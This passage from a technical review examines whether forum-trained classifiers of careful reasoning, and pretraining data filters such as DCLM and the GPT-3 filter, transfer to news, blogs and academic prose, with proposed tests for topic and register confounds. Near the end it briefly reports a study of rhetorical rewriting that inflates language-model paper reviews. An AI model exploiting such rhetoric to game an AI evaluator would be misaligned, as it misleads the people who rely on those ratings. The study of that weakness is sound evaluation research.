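Choi and colleagues also tried training data from Wikipedia, which gave an F score of 45 across the new sentences. Adding the biology papers lowered the score to 34, because the combined detector flagged so many sentences that only 21% of its flags were correct. A likely cause is the definition of the label. The Wikipedia annotators had been looking for "weasel words", vague phrases such as "some people claim" that suggest a source without naming one, which readers would usually consider careless. A detector trained on these labels treats honest doubt and evasive sourcing as the same thing. This is a particular problem for news,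 where so many sentences report what somebody claims.

The forecasting study measured uncertainty with a model known for its results on this same Wikipedia benchmark. The examples that Zong and colleagues print are reassuring, since the highest-scoring sentences contain "probably" and "it seems unlikely". Still, vague wording could explain some of the difference between good and bad forecasters.

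The choice of detector can change which genre appears to hedge more. The detector trained on biology papers labelled 16% of sentences in the abstracts and 19% in the newspapers as uncertain. The tuned version labelled 15% and 14%, respectively. Choi and colleagues considered both sets of figures unreliable and drew no conclusion from them.

Phrase matching of this kind is now out of date, and a current language model would probably recognise hedges more accurately. But the problem with the Wikipedia labels would remain, because a better model would reproduce the labels more closely.

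### Citing sources and evidence

Top forecasters on Good Judgment Open quoted outside material more often than the bottom group did. Starting a sentence with "According to" was also among the strongest signs of a top forecaster. Naming a source is optional on that forum, so the people who do it stand out.

Newsrooms, unlike forums, expect writers to attribute their claims, so "according to" appears in careful and careless news articles alike and does little to separate them. A classifier that rewards the phrase would generally score news higher than blogs, but it would do little to identify which news articles are well sourced.

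Quotation is even less stable, because people quote for different reasons in different places. On the forecasting forum, quoted text is usually evidence from an outside source such as a newspaper or Wikipedia. Commenters on Change My View sometimes quote the person they are arguing with to answer point by point. Reporters quote the people they interview, such as eyewitnesses.

A classifier that looks for evidence itself, instead of quotation marks and set phrases, is more likely to work outside the forum. In *How to Handle Different Types of Out-of-Distribution Scenarios in Computational Argumentation?*, Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2023) tested language models on eleven tasks in which the topic, source or language differed between training and testing. One task was to decide whether a sentence is relevant evidence on a given topic. Their best small model scored 78.6 out of 100 on topics absent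 from its training data, against 80.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned version whose training data covered the same topics. The two-point loss is small, but only the topic changed in this test, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy would fall between forum posts and journal articles.

In *Towards a Holistic View on Argument Quality Prediction*, Fromm, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model that recognises evidence also recognises good arguments. They trained it on Wikipedia sentences labelled for how clearly each gives evidence from a study or an expert. On arguments written by crowd workers, its scores correlated at 0.29 with human ratings of quality, compared with 0.47 for a model trained directly on such ratings. Evidence is therefore part of what people reward in an argument, and a model can learn to recognise some of it from edited prose. The gap between the two models shows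 that the raters were also responding to other things.

### Engaging opposing views

Of these virtues, considering both sides has the least direct evidence. Zong and colleagues found that the top group of forecasters used more of every kind of linking word they counted, including those that mark a comparison or contrast. "However" at the start of a sentence was among the phrases with the largest weights. This fits the idea that good forecasters consider both sides, but "however" can introduce any contrast, and the researchers report no matching figures for the analysts.

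A classifier has to work out which side each passage supports before it can tell whether a text states the other side fairly. This task is called stance detection, and it involves labelling a text as for, against or neutral towards a claim. Waldis and colleagues tested it across three datasets drawn from social media, news and online debates, training on some and testing on another. The same small model that did so well on evidence scored 33.0, about the same as random guessing among three labels. An ordinary fine-tuned version scored 63.3 when its training data included the same sources as the test.

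On a related task, labelling arguments as for, against or neutral, a change of topic alone lowered the model's score by less than one point (74.6 against 75.2). The score collapsed when the genre changed, but some of that drop is prior shift, because the three stance datasets also differ greatly in how common each label is. Adjusting the cut-offs might recover part of it, so these results don't prove that a change of genre does far more harm than a change of topic.

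Larger models did better on these datasets when Waldis and colleagues gave them instructions and a few examples instead of training them. This suggests that a model can avoid some of the loss by not learning patterns specific to one source. But on tasks where only the topic changed, the small trained model did better than the large ones.

Engagement with opposing views also takes a different form outside the forum. A forum reply usually answers somebody who is present and can object, often by repeating their words. A review article describes a rival theory without addressing its supporters, who may be long dead. Even within one forum, human annotators agreed poorly on the humility codebook's label for respectful engagement. A small classifier trained on such labels would have little chance of recognising respectful engagement in text where it takes a different form.

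### Length, numbers and grammar

Top forecasters wrote longer justifications than other forecasters, averaging 69 tokens against 47, and 18.5% of theirs had 100 tokens or more, against 8.3%. A longer justification has room for more reasons, so length may be a fair sign of effort on this forum. But almost every news article on the web is longer than 69 words. If a classifier has learned that longer is better, it will give nearly all of them the highest score for length, so that feature won't help distinguish them.

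Harder language also went with accuracy on the forum. Zong and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of marketing journals, in which award-winning articles were easier to read than others. The findings don't contradict each other, because awards and forecast accuracy are different labels, but they show that a developer can't assume readers of academic prose reward the complexity that goes with skill on a forum.

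Numbers are more promising, because a specific figure is often a piece of evidence in a newspaper or a journal as well as on a forum. They were more common in the better group in both datasets, although the difference among analysts wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But sports results, price lists and recipes are full of numbers for other reasons, so a filter that scores pages higher for containing numbers would need a separate check that the page contains an argument.

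The most consistent differences are in verb use and references to time. In both datasets, the better group used fewer verbs and referred less to the present and future, and these differences all remained significant after correction. The better group also referred more to the past in both datasets. Zong and colleagues suggest that the past provides more reliable evidence about what is likely to happen.

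However, these features may have carried over because both datasets consist of predictions. In a forecast, "will" often signals overconfidence, and "it will be" and "there will be" were among the phrases that counted most against a forecaster. But in a news report, "the council will publish new figures in March" is just a schedule. Similarly, a history page refers to the past throughout, whether or not its evidence is good. Features that transferred from one kind of forecast to another may therefore fail on text that isn't a forecast.

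Pronouns are an unreliable feature. The bottom forecasters used more pronouns overall, while the top forecasters used slightly more first-person pronouns, but the first-person difference was not significant after correction. The researchers report no significant difference in pronouns for the analysts. This is a problem for labels of intellectual humility that depend on first-person opinions, because even on a forum "I" and "my" are only weakly related to being right. Outside the forum, these words mostly reflect the register of the text.

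### Courtesy and tone

A forum classifier is likely to learn some signs of courtesy, which is easy to confuse with fairness to opponents. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, measured how well politeness classifiers transfer between two communities. They collected requests among Wikipedia editors and among users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Five people rated the politeness of each request, and the researchers trained classifiers to separate the most polite quarter from the least polite.

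| Test set | Trained on the same community | Trained on the other community | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 78.2% | 67.5% | 80.9% |
| Wikipedia | 83.8% | 75.4% | 86.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the classifier trained on Wikipedia kept well over half of its possible advantage over guessing on Stack Exchange. But the two datasets are very similar. Both contain two-sentence requests from one user to another, rated in the same way, and the researchers left out requests with middling ratings. Moving to news or academic prose would be a much larger change.

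These classifiers used single words together with features taken from linguistic theories of politeness, such as thanking, apologising and asking indirectly. Adding the politeness features improved accuracy on Stack Exchange by 3.7 points when the training data came from Stack Exchange, and by 3.3 points when it came from Wikipedia. Because these gains were similar, training on Wikipedia instead of Stack Exchange lowered accuracy by about ten points with or without the added features.

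Two of these features, hedges and markers of fact such as "in fact" or "really", are relevant to careful reasoning. People rated requests with hedges as slightly more polite than average, and requests with markers of fact as less polite. An example about a Wikipedia edit shows why: "in fact you did link" contradicts the person addressed. In a science article, "in fact" often corrects a common mistake without offending anyone. A classifier that learned to associate markers of fact with impoliteness would penalise writers for stating what the evidence shows.

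Courtesy can also correlate negatively with some community labels. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that the Stack Exchange users with the highest reputations were less polite than those with the lowest. A classifier trained on reputation could therefore learn to prefer blunt writing, while one trained on annotators' ratings of respect would learn to prefer polite writing.

Most courtesy markers don't belong in edited prose. Journalists don't thank their readers or apologise for bothering them in an article, and leaving out these courtesies isn't a sign of disrespect.

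Emotional tone may carry over somewhat better. The top forecasters used less emotional language than the bottom group. Quensel and colleagues found that most emotions had effects in the same direction in both argument datasets. Disgust lowered the ratings and the chances of a delta, as did guilt or shame, while fear raised both. The arguments that expressed disgust often attacked someone, as when one commenter called another's thinking "very dumb".

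Fromm and colleagues found no clear relation between emotion and quality in more than 40,000 arguments from four datasets. But their model only separated emotional arguments from unemotional ones, so the negative effect of disgust and the positive effect of fear could have cancelled out. An overall measure of emotion is therefore a poor guide, and hostility is a more plausible feature to use. Hostile quotations could still cause errors, though, as arrogant quotations did for the humility classifier.

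### Losses when a whole classifier moves

An epistemic-virtue classifier combines many such features into one score. The closest measurements of how well a combined score transfers come from research on argument quality. Fromm and colleagues trained the same kind of encoder on each of four datasets and tested each trained model on all four. Two of the datasets contain sentences from online debate portals, and the other two contain crowdsourced arguments. The figures below are correlations between the models' scores and human ratings, in per cent, so 100 would be perfect agreement.

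| Training data | Size | Tested on portal set 1 | Tested on portal set 2 | Tested on crowd set 1 | Tested on crowd set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portal set 1 | 1,052 | 19.0 | 42.5 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| Portal set 2 | 5,375 | 18.9 | 47.5 | 17.1 | 8.0 |
| Crowd set 1 | 5,300 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 34.2 | 38.9 |
| Crowd set 2 | 30,497 | 26.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 | 48.1 |

The worst losses are in the last column, where the predictions of models trained on the debate portals had correlations of only 3% and 8% with the ratings in the largest crowd set, while the model trained on the other crowd set reached 38.9%. The amount of training data can't explain the gap, since portal set 2 and crowd set 1 are almost the same size.

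Those two figures are the most extreme in the table. The same portal models did better on the smaller crowd set, with 15% and 17%, and transfer in the other direction was better still, at 23% to 37%. On portal set 1, both crowd models outperformed the model trained on that set, which had only about a thousand training arguments. Quoting only the 3% would exaggerate how badly judgements of quality transfer, but transfer from forum-like text is still the weaker direction.

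The datasets also define quality differently. Raters judged how convincing or how easy to interpret an argument was in the portal sets, and whether they would recommend it for a speech in the crowd sets. Fromm and colleagues argue that the definition matters less than the source of the text, because the two portal sets transferred reasonably well in one direction (42.5%) despite their different definitions. But the portal and crowd sets differ in both source and definition, so the table doesn't fully separate the two effects.

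Training on several datasets helped a great deal. A model trained on everything except crowd set 2 reached 46.5% on it, close to the 48.1% of a model trained on crowd set 2 itself, so the researchers recommend combining all available data. But the training mix included crowd set 1, which has the same kind of text and the same kind of rating as crowd set 2. The result shows that it helps to have the target genre in the training data, but not how well a mixture of forums would prepare a classifier for journal articles.

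Detecting claims is simpler than judging quality, but a claim detector trained on a different kind of text still does worse than one trained on the kind being tested. Wührl and Klinger (2021), in *Claim Detection in Biomedical Twitter Posts*, trained one model to recognise tweets that make a medical claim and another to recognise paragraphs of persuasive essays that contain a claim. On tweets, the tweet model had an F1 of 0.70 and the essay model 0.59. On essays, the essay model had an F1 of 0.98 and the tweet model 0.83.

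The 0.83 may reflect how common claims are in the essays rather than a successful move from social media to formal prose. The essay model found every paragraph with a claim and was right 96% of the time. Nearly all paragraphs in persuasive essays probably contain a claim, compared with only 45% of the tweets, so a model could get such scores by labelling every paragraph positive. The developer should therefore compare a high score in a new genre with the score for labelling every text positive.

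Wührl and Klinger cite Daxenberger and colleagues (2017), who found that varied training data made claim detection more robust in unfamiliar domains. In Wührl and Klinger's own experiment, adding essays to the training tweets lowered the score on tweets from 0.70 to 0.66. Variety seems to help when a developer has no data from the target genre, but it can hurt performance when suitable data exists.

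Many of these figures come from old models, so the exact losses are mostly of historical interest. But the general pattern has persisted, and Feger and colleagues still found large losses in argument detection in 2025.

### What carries over, feature by feature

The ratings in this table combine the measurements above with inference about news, blogs and academic prose, where few of the features have been tested directly.

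| Feature | Outside the forum | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of hedging | Changes direction, depending on the label and on whether the comparison is between writers or within one writer's work | Moderate that the direction varies; weak on the reasons |
| Evidence for a claim | Probably carries over if the classifier recognises the evidence itself | Moderate for new topics; weak for new genres |
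| Quotation marks and "according to" | Largely disappears in news, where attribution is routine | Weak; mostly inference from how each genre works |
| Engaging opposing views | The virtue carries over, but its quote-and-answer form disappears | Weak; the closest test is stance detection, which failed across sources |
| Length | Disappears, because nearly all articles are longer than forum replies | Strong on one forum; inference for the web |
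| Difficult language | May change direction in academic prose | Weak; the studies used different labels |
| Numbers | Carries over, except on pages that list figures without arguing | Moderate; one study with two datasets |
| Past instead of present and future | Carries over between kinds of forecast; doubtful elsewhere | Moderate for forecasts; none for other text |
| Fewer verbs | Carries over between kinds of forecast | Moderate for forecasts; none for other text |
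| First-person pronouns | Disappears in most news and changes form in academic prose | Weak even on the forum |
| Personal stories | May change direction where writers are expected to be impersonal | Weak; the result depends on the statistical model |
| Courtesy | Disappears where the writer addresses nobody | Strong for losses between two communities; inference for edited prose |
| Hostile tone | Probably carries over, if the classifier can set quotations aside | Weak to moderate; small effects in two datasets |

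## Looking at what a forum-trained filter selects from a web crawl

A filter adds up the effects of thousands of features like those in the table above. A developer can see the combined result by running the filter on a crawl and comparing the pages it selects with the full crawl. Researchers have done this in detail for the DCLM filter, the fastText classifier from *DataComp-LM* whose positive examples include top-voted Reddit answers.

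The DCLM filter is only a partial stand-in for an epistemic-virtue classifier. Its developers wanted training data that would improve a language model's benchmark results, and they didn't label any text for careful reasoning. But like such a classifier, it uses forum votes as labels and then scores the whole web, and researchers have measured how much news, blog text and academic prose it keeps.

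### Training the DCLM filter

Li and colleagues trained the filter on 200,000 positive and 200,000 negative texts. Half of the positives come from r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The other half come from OpenHermes 2.5, a dataset of instructions and answers mostly written by OpenAI's GPT-4. The negatives are random pages from a web crawl that had already gone through basic cleaning.

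For each ELI5 example, the researchers joined a question to its top-voted answer. The question needed a score of at least 0 and at least three comments, and the answer needed a score of at least 5. When answers tied, they took the longest. Because the negatives were random web pages, the classifier only had to distinguish question-answer pairs from ordinary web pages.

This was partly deliberate, since Li and colleagues wanted positives on a wide range of subjects, in the form of instructions or questions with answers. To keep the classifier from relying on artifacts, they deleted the headings "See Also" and "References" when they tried Wikipedia as a source of positives, because at least one of the two appears in 90% of articles. But all the ELI5 examples are in question-and-answer form, which a developer can't remove by deleting a heading.

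### The formats that the filter keeps

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats to find out what such filters select. They drafted the categories themselves and revised them while checking how a large language model applied them. They then trained a small encoder to predict the large model's labels. On pages where the large model was confident, the encoder assigned the same format 92% of the time.

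The researchers ran the DCLM filter on a cleaned web crawl of 200 billion tokens and kept the highest-scoring documents, 30 billion tokens in total. The proportions of formats and topics in the selected text are called the filter's implicit domain mixture because they are a side effect of selecting high scores. The researchers did the same with FineWeb-Edu, which predicts how educational a language model would rate a page.

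The DCLM filter selects 30 billion of the crawl's 200 billion tokens, so it would keep 15% of every format if selection did not depend on format. It keeps about half of all Q&A forum text, which goes from 1.6 billion tokens (0.8% of the crawl) to 0.78 billion (2.6% of the selected text). News articles fall from 18 billion tokens to 1.17 billion, or 6.5% of the original amount.

The table gives the same calculation for other formats. The ratios compare a format's share of the selected text with its share of the crawl, so 1 means no change. The amounts kept are approximate because they come from rounded shares.

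| Format | Share of crawl | Share of DCLM selection | DCLM ratio | Amount DCLM keeps | FineWeb-Edu ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q&A forum | 0.8% | 2.6% | 3.2 | 49% | 1.5 |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 5.4% | 2.9 | 43% | 0.7 |
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 6.9% | 1.9 | 29% | 4.2 |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 4.9% | 1.8 | 27% | 3.6 |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6% | 11.0% | 1.7 | 25% | 2.1 |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 12.4% | 1.5 | 22% | 0.5 |
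| Personal blog | 22.9% | 26.0% | 1.1 | 17% | 0.7 |
| News article | 9.0% | 3.9% | 0.4 | 6.5% | 0.7 |
| Product page | 11.5% | 2.8% | 0.2 | 4% | 0.4 |

Some of these categories are narrower or wider than their names suggest. Reddit threads count as comment sections, because the researchers merged discussion forums with comment sections after the large model had trouble telling them apart. Q&A forums are sites with an explicit question-and-answer layout, such as Stack Exchange. The news category covers journalists' reports on current events, such as the newspaper report on the speed limit, and the DCLM filter discards most of it. Editorials, essays and long magazine features, including any about the same road, count as nonfiction writing, which the filter favours, keeping about a quarter of it.

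Comparison with FineWeb-Edu suggests that a filter's positive examples influence which formats it keeps. Both filters selected the same amount of text from the same crawl. The DCLM filter raised the share of comment sections by half, while FineWeb-Edu cut it by half. But the filters also differ in classifier type and in what they predict, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to ELI5. OpenHermes also pairs questions or instructions with answers, and could have produced much of the preference for Q&A forums by itself.

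Li and colleagues normally keep the top 10% of documents, a stricter cut than Wettig and colleagues used. The skew towards favoured formats would probably be stronger at the 10% threshold.

### The topics that the filter keeps

The DCLM filter also changes the mix of topics, though less than FineWeb-Edu does. It doubles the share of science and technology and raises the share of politics from 7.9% to 12.4%. Home and hobbies fall to 0.4 times their share of the crawl, and fashion and beauty to 0.3 times.

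Format and topic are nearly independent in this crawl. They score about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means a page's topic gives no information about its format and 1 means the topic fully determines it. The low share of news is therefore unlikely to be due only to the topics newspapers cover.

Software development's share of the selected text is 2.2 times its share of the crawl, which seems to conflict with a more recent analysis. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the DCLM filter keeps too little text related to code. The paper's method repeatedly adds the documents that differ most from those already selected. Models trained on web text selected this way did better on code than models trained on the DCLM filter's selection.

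Both findings could be true, because Wettig and colleagues compared the selected text with the original crawl, while Ma and colleagues compared it with the output of a rival method. A filter can keep more than a proportional share of pages about software and still keep less code than another method would. Also, pages about software development don't always contain code. Ma and colleagues were promoting their own method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

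### Whether news deserves a larger share

A low share for news might be reasonable for a filter that selects careful reasoning, because many news reports state what happened without arguing for anything. Judging the mixture requires an estimate of how much careful text each format contains, which Wettig and colleagues didn't measure.

Even without such an estimate, the share of each format that the filter keeps limits how well it could be doing. If a fifth of the text in every format were careful, the filter would find at most about a third of the careful news, because it keeps only 6.5% of all news. It keeps 49% of Q&A forum text, so at least about 60% of the forum text it keeps would be careless. Better ranking within each format couldn't fix either problem while the filter kept the same share of each format.

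If careful text were much rarer in news than on Q&A forums, the same proportions could be about right. The calculation shows how a single cut-off can be too strict for one format and too lenient for another.

Benchmark results partly support the filter's treatment of news. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mix of formats that most improved results on two question-answering tests. The best mixture they found cut news further than the DCLM filter did, to 0.3 times its share of the crawl, and raised Q&A forums to 3.5 times theirs. It also raised academic writing to 6.3 times its share, far more than the filter did. It reduced comment sections to 0.7 times their share, whereas the filter had increased them.

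But these are the best proportions for answering test questions, where Q&A forums have an obvious advantage. The best mixture also varied greatly between the two tests. For one, it gave tutorials 5.7 times their share and academic writing only 0.7 times. For the other, the figures were 1.5 and 6.2. The best mixture for careful reasoning could differ from both.

### Selection within formats

The DCLM filter does more than sort pages by format. To see how much of its benefit comes from its mix of topics and formats alone, Wettig and colleagues copied the filter's proportions but chose documents at random within each combination of topic and format. They then trained a language model with about 1.4 billion parameters on those documents and tested it on nine benchmarks.

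| Training data | DCLM filter | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered crawl | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| Random documents in the filter's format proportions | 52.0% | 52.5% |
| Random documents in the filter's topic and format proportions | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| Documents chosen by the filter | 55.1% | 54.2% |
| Gain recovered by topic and format together | 35% | 84% |

Most of FineWeb-Edu's gain comes from favouring certain kinds of page, while most of the DCLM filter's gain seems to come from choosing among pages of the same topic and format. The differences are only a few points, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Both filters also beat random selection when the researchers fixed the proportions of topics and formats in advance.

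This suggests that the DCLM filter does more than detect Q&A pages. What it learned from its positive examples also helps it choose among news articles or among blog posts. Wettig and colleagues suggest that properties their categories don't capture, such as misspellings and factual errors, might explain the difference.

However, the experiment doesn't identify what the filter is selecting for, because the twenty-four formats are broad. A report on a court case and an article answering readers' questions about a new tax are both news, and the filter could select the second over the first because it explains things in the style of ELI5. That would count as selection within a format even if it had nothing to do with careful reasoning.

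A gain on benchmarks is also weak evidence that a filter agrees with careful readers. Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for identifying good training data. A filter can therefore be excellent at selecting training data and still rank pages differently from people who read them for their reasoning.

### Changing the positive examples

If a filter's preferences come from its positive examples, replacing those examples should change its results. Li and colleagues tested this with fastText, keeping the training set size, the negative examples and the 10% threshold the same. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on each selection and scored it on 22 tasks, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

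The mixture of ELI5 and OpenHermes gave the best result, at 41.0. A combination of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit gave 37.5, Wikipedia alone gave 35.7, and pages linked from Reddit alone gave 34.7. The researchers tested ELI5 and OpenHermes together, so these figures don't show whether the Reddit answers or the synthetic ones were responsible for the higher score.

*Quality Classifier Comparison*, an informal log from the open language-model project Marin, compares filters trained on different positive examples. The negative examples were 200,000 pages from the DCLM project's cleaned crawl. The developers applied the filters to a web corpus, kept the top 20% and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on it. They concluded that adding more ELI5 text improved performance more than adding more OpenHermes text.

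This suggests that the forum half of the DCLM positives is useful on its own. But the log's written conclusions are a few lines long and contain no figures, so it isn't clear how large the difference was or whether it would appear in a second run.

According to the log, Stack Exchange posts also gave the best results on bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with Wikipedia fairly close behind. Wikipedia and academic papers did especially well on the project's internal evaluation. But in the tests by Li and colleagues, Wikipedia did much worse than ELI5 and OpenHermes. The two projects used different models, data and measures. The best source of positives may depend on how the developer evaluates the result, so a developer who wanted careful reasoning would have to measure it directly.

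### High accuracy and outside measures of quality

Reddit votes can also label web pages directly. To build a training corpus for GPT-2, OpenAI collected pages linked from Reddit posts that had received at least three upvotes. A classifier that uses these linked pages as positive examples might transfer more easily to general web text, because it is already trained on web pages.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) studied a filter of this kind. They rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-3 filter from its published description. It is a linear classifier whose features are words and short word sequences. Its positive text came in equal parts from an open copy of the Reddit-linked collection, Wikipedia and books, and its negative text came from Common Crawl.

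The filter distinguished its reference sources from random web pages with 91.7% accuracy on held-out texts. Gururangan and colleagues also compared its scores with several outside measures of quality.

For news, they scored about 9,900 articles from outlets that fact-checkers rated as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two groups. The ratings apply to whole outlets, so some articles will be more or less careful than their outlet's rating suggests. Even so, a filter that responded strongly to factual care should have scored the two groups somewhat differently across more than 17,000 articles.

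They also scored 12,100 essays from an English test for non-native speakers. The filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) and depended far more on the essay question. In a regression that included both, the gap between essays with high and low marks was less than 8 percentage points, while answering a question about advertisements raised the score by 67 points over the baseline question. A weak essay about advertisements would usually score above a strong essay about travelling in a group.

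Similarly, among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, the filter scored nonfiction and novels higher than poetry and plays. The prize-winning poetry and plays even scored lower than amateur fiction. Literary merit and careful reasoning are different qualities, but the scores again varied with genre.

### Whose writing scores well

Gururangan and colleagues also collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers, which let them compare many writers working in one format. They scored every article and compared each newspaper's average score with information about the school and its area.

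Papers from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each link was modest when the others were held constant. A doubling of local home values was associated with an average score about one percentage point higher, as was a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. Together, the factors in the analysis explained 14% of the variation between schools.

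Some of these differences could reflect better teaching or more time to edit, so they don't prove that the filter scored equally good articles differently. But the labels didn't train the classifier to reward reasoning rather than the polish that comes with a school's resources.

Within opinion articles, topic and style had larger effects. Articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and each doubling of length added 9 points. With topic and length held constant, first- or second-person pronouns lowered the score by 5 points. First-person opinion was the most common sign of humility in D'Alonzo and colleagues' codebook, so a student would tend to score lower on this filter for writing "I think".

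### Replies and links give opposite results for news

The GPT-3 filter's positive examples come from three sources, so its results can't be attributed to Reddit alone. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) separated the sources by keeping the same kind of linear classifier and the same negatives and changing only the positive text. One version used only pages linked from Reddit, and another used only Wikipedia.

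They took 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page describing their creator and grouped them into 50 topics using the words on those pages. They then used the filters to score one other page from each site. If a filter kept the top 10% of all pages regardless of topic, it would keep 10% of the pages in each topic.

The filter trained on Reddit-linked pages kept 32% of pages from news and media sites, and 20% from sites about software and data. It kept 43% of pages from people who described themselves as game developers and 34% from software engineers. When the researchers instead removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, they removed 20% of those from real-estate sites and 31% of those by home inspectors. The Wikipedia version favoured different topics, keeping 26% of pages from sites about research and universities and 25% from sites about film production.

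Lucy and colleagues also found that many topics affected the scores more than a site's geographic region or whether its creator was a person or an organisation. Longer pages scored higher too. They conclude that some quality filters act partly as topic filters. They didn't measure page quality within each topic, so some favoured topics may contain better writing.

The filter trained on pages that Reddit users linked to kept about three times as much from news sites as random selection would have. By contrast, the DCLM filter, trained partly on answers that Reddit users wrote, kept less than half as much from them as random selection would have.

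A plausible explanation for the difference is the contents of the positive sets, although the two studies also used different crawls and defined news differently, and the DCLM filter had synthetic positives as well. Gururangan and colleagues found that the most common sites in the Reddit-linked collection were news outlets, led by the BBC and the Guardian, so a classifier trained on that collection has many examples of news prose among its positives. When the positives are ELI5 answers, the classifier learns from examples of people explaining things to each other, and most of the news in its training data is among the random negatives. Reddit users may have been voting on replies or on links, so knowing that a filter's labels came from their votes is not enough to predict how it will score news.

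## Testing whether the score follows reasoning, register or topic

Before using a classifier to score a crawl, a developer can test what raises its scores by changing the topic, community or register of the text and measuring how the scores change.

### Holding out topics and communities

Developers usually test a classifier on a random sample of posts left out of training. This makes the test too easy, because replies from the same thread can end up in both the training and test sets. A classifier trained on one reply about the speed limit can then do well on another by matching its vocabulary. Leaving whole topics out of training prevents this, and leaving out whole communities also stops the classifier from benefiting from local habits of writing and voting.

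To hold out topics, the developer sorts the posts into, say, ten groups by subject, trains on nine groups and tests on the tenth, repeating this until every group has been tested once. The procedure for communities is the same. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.84 on random posts, 0.80 on new topics and 0.66 on new communities (invented figures). Such a classifier depends little on the vocabulary of particular topics, but much of what it learned applies only to the communities it was trained on.

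Waldis and colleagues used topic splits of this kind for several tasks, including choosing the better argument in each of 9,100 pairs on 22 topics. They ran every task with three random seeds to account for chance. Fine-tuned models gave less stable results on unseen topics and domains than on random splits. Their loss, the error that a model minimises as it learns, was also a poorer guide to their performance. The version of a classifier with the lowest loss may therefore not be the best one for new topics.

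They also measured how much the held-out texts differed from the training texts. A program sorted all the texts into two clusters by meaning, and they checked how closely the clusters matched the split between training and test data. On a scale where 0 is a chance match and 100 is a perfect one, the argument-quality task scored 78.6, while a task on classifying arguments as for or against scored 28.7. Test data on "unseen topics" may therefore differ a lot or a little from the training data, so the developer should report this score with the classifier's test result.

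When a classifier performs worse on a new community, the drop alone doesn't show whether the classifier learned artifacts or the community votes by different standards, as the software forums on Nabble did. Topic and community also overlap, since a cycling forum mostly discusses cycling. With at least two communities for each topic, one can be held out while the topic stays in training.

Good results on new communities are also only limited evidence that a classifier will work on general web text. The communities are all forums, so their members write in similar registers, and the test includes no news reports or journal articles. A classifier that passes could still fail on newspaper text, although one that fails on an unfamiliar forum is unlikely to do better on a newspaper.

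### Predicting the score from labels alone

The developer can also check how well a page's topic and format alone predict its score. To do this, the developer labels each page in a sample of the crawl by topic and format, for instance with an encoder like the one Wettig and colleagues trained, then predicts each page's score as the average score of other pages with the same two labels. If these averages account for 70% of the variation in scores, the classifier is mostly sorting pages by topic and format, whereas if they account for 10%, most of the variation is between pages that share both labels.

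Neither figure shows whether the classifier measures reasoning. Careful writing may actually be more common in some formats, and the variation that the labels can't predict includes differences in spelling, length and polish within a format.

A related check predicts the votes, rather than the scores, from the topic labels. Suppose a forum has 100 high-voted replies, 80 about software and 20 about politics, and 100 low-voted replies with the proportions reversed. Ranking every software reply above every political one gives an AUC of 0.80. In general, for two topics, the best AUC from topic alone is ½ + ½|a − b|, where a and b are one topic's shares of the high-voted and low-voted replies. For software in this example, a is 0.8 and b is 0.2.

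A classifier with an AUC of 0.75 on these replies may have learned something beyond topic. If it ranks 75% of pairs correctly whether or not the two replies share a topic, its AUC among replies on a single topic is still 0.75, while the baseline's falls to 0.5.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a real case of this problem in medical images. The researchers had processed the embeddings (the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents its input) of chest X-rays to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for a collapsed lung. A model using the processed embeddings predicted the tube with an AUC of 0.804, compared with 0.886 from the diagnosis alone, so the embeddings seemed to reveal nothing more than the diagnosis did. But among patients with the same diagnosis, a model still detected the tube with an AUC of 0.771.

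The same remedy works for text. The developer should calculate the AUC for the whole sample and separately within each stratum, a group of documents with the same topic or format. AUCs from small strata are unreliable, so the developer may need to merge some of the rarer categories.

### Rewriting the same text in two ways

A more direct test is to change either the register or the reasoning of the same text. A language model can rewrite a forum reply as a news report that keeps every reason, and separately remove the reply's evidence or its mention of the opposing view while keeping the forum register. A classifier that measures careful reasoning should score the news report about the same as the original reply, and the weakened reply clearly lower.

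The scores in this example are invented and use a scale from 0 to 1. The original reply about the speed limit scores 0.70. It scores 0.45 when rewritten as a news report, 0.71 without the injury figures, and 0.73 without the point that injuries were already falling. The classifier appears to give lower scores to the news register and slightly higher scores when the writer leaves out evidence.

Before accepting this conclusion, the developer has to consider what else the rewriting model changed. It may have corrected the spelling and smoothed the sentences in all three versions. If the classifier gives higher scores to tidy prose, these edits could have offset the drop in score from removing evidence in the weakened replies.

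A likely example comes from *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), which compares the ratings that language models give to scientific papers before and after rhetorical rewriting. Among papers that GPT-5.5 first rated 3 or below, the average rating rose from 3.00 to 3.50 when the rewriting presented their novelty more positively, and to 3.42 when it presented their novelty more negatively. Rewriting in either direction could have improved the prose, and papers selected for a low first rating would tend to score higher on a second reading even if nobody had changed them. The 0.08 difference between the two rewritten versions is therefore a better estimate of the effect of the rhetoric's direction than either increase.

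### Rewriting twice

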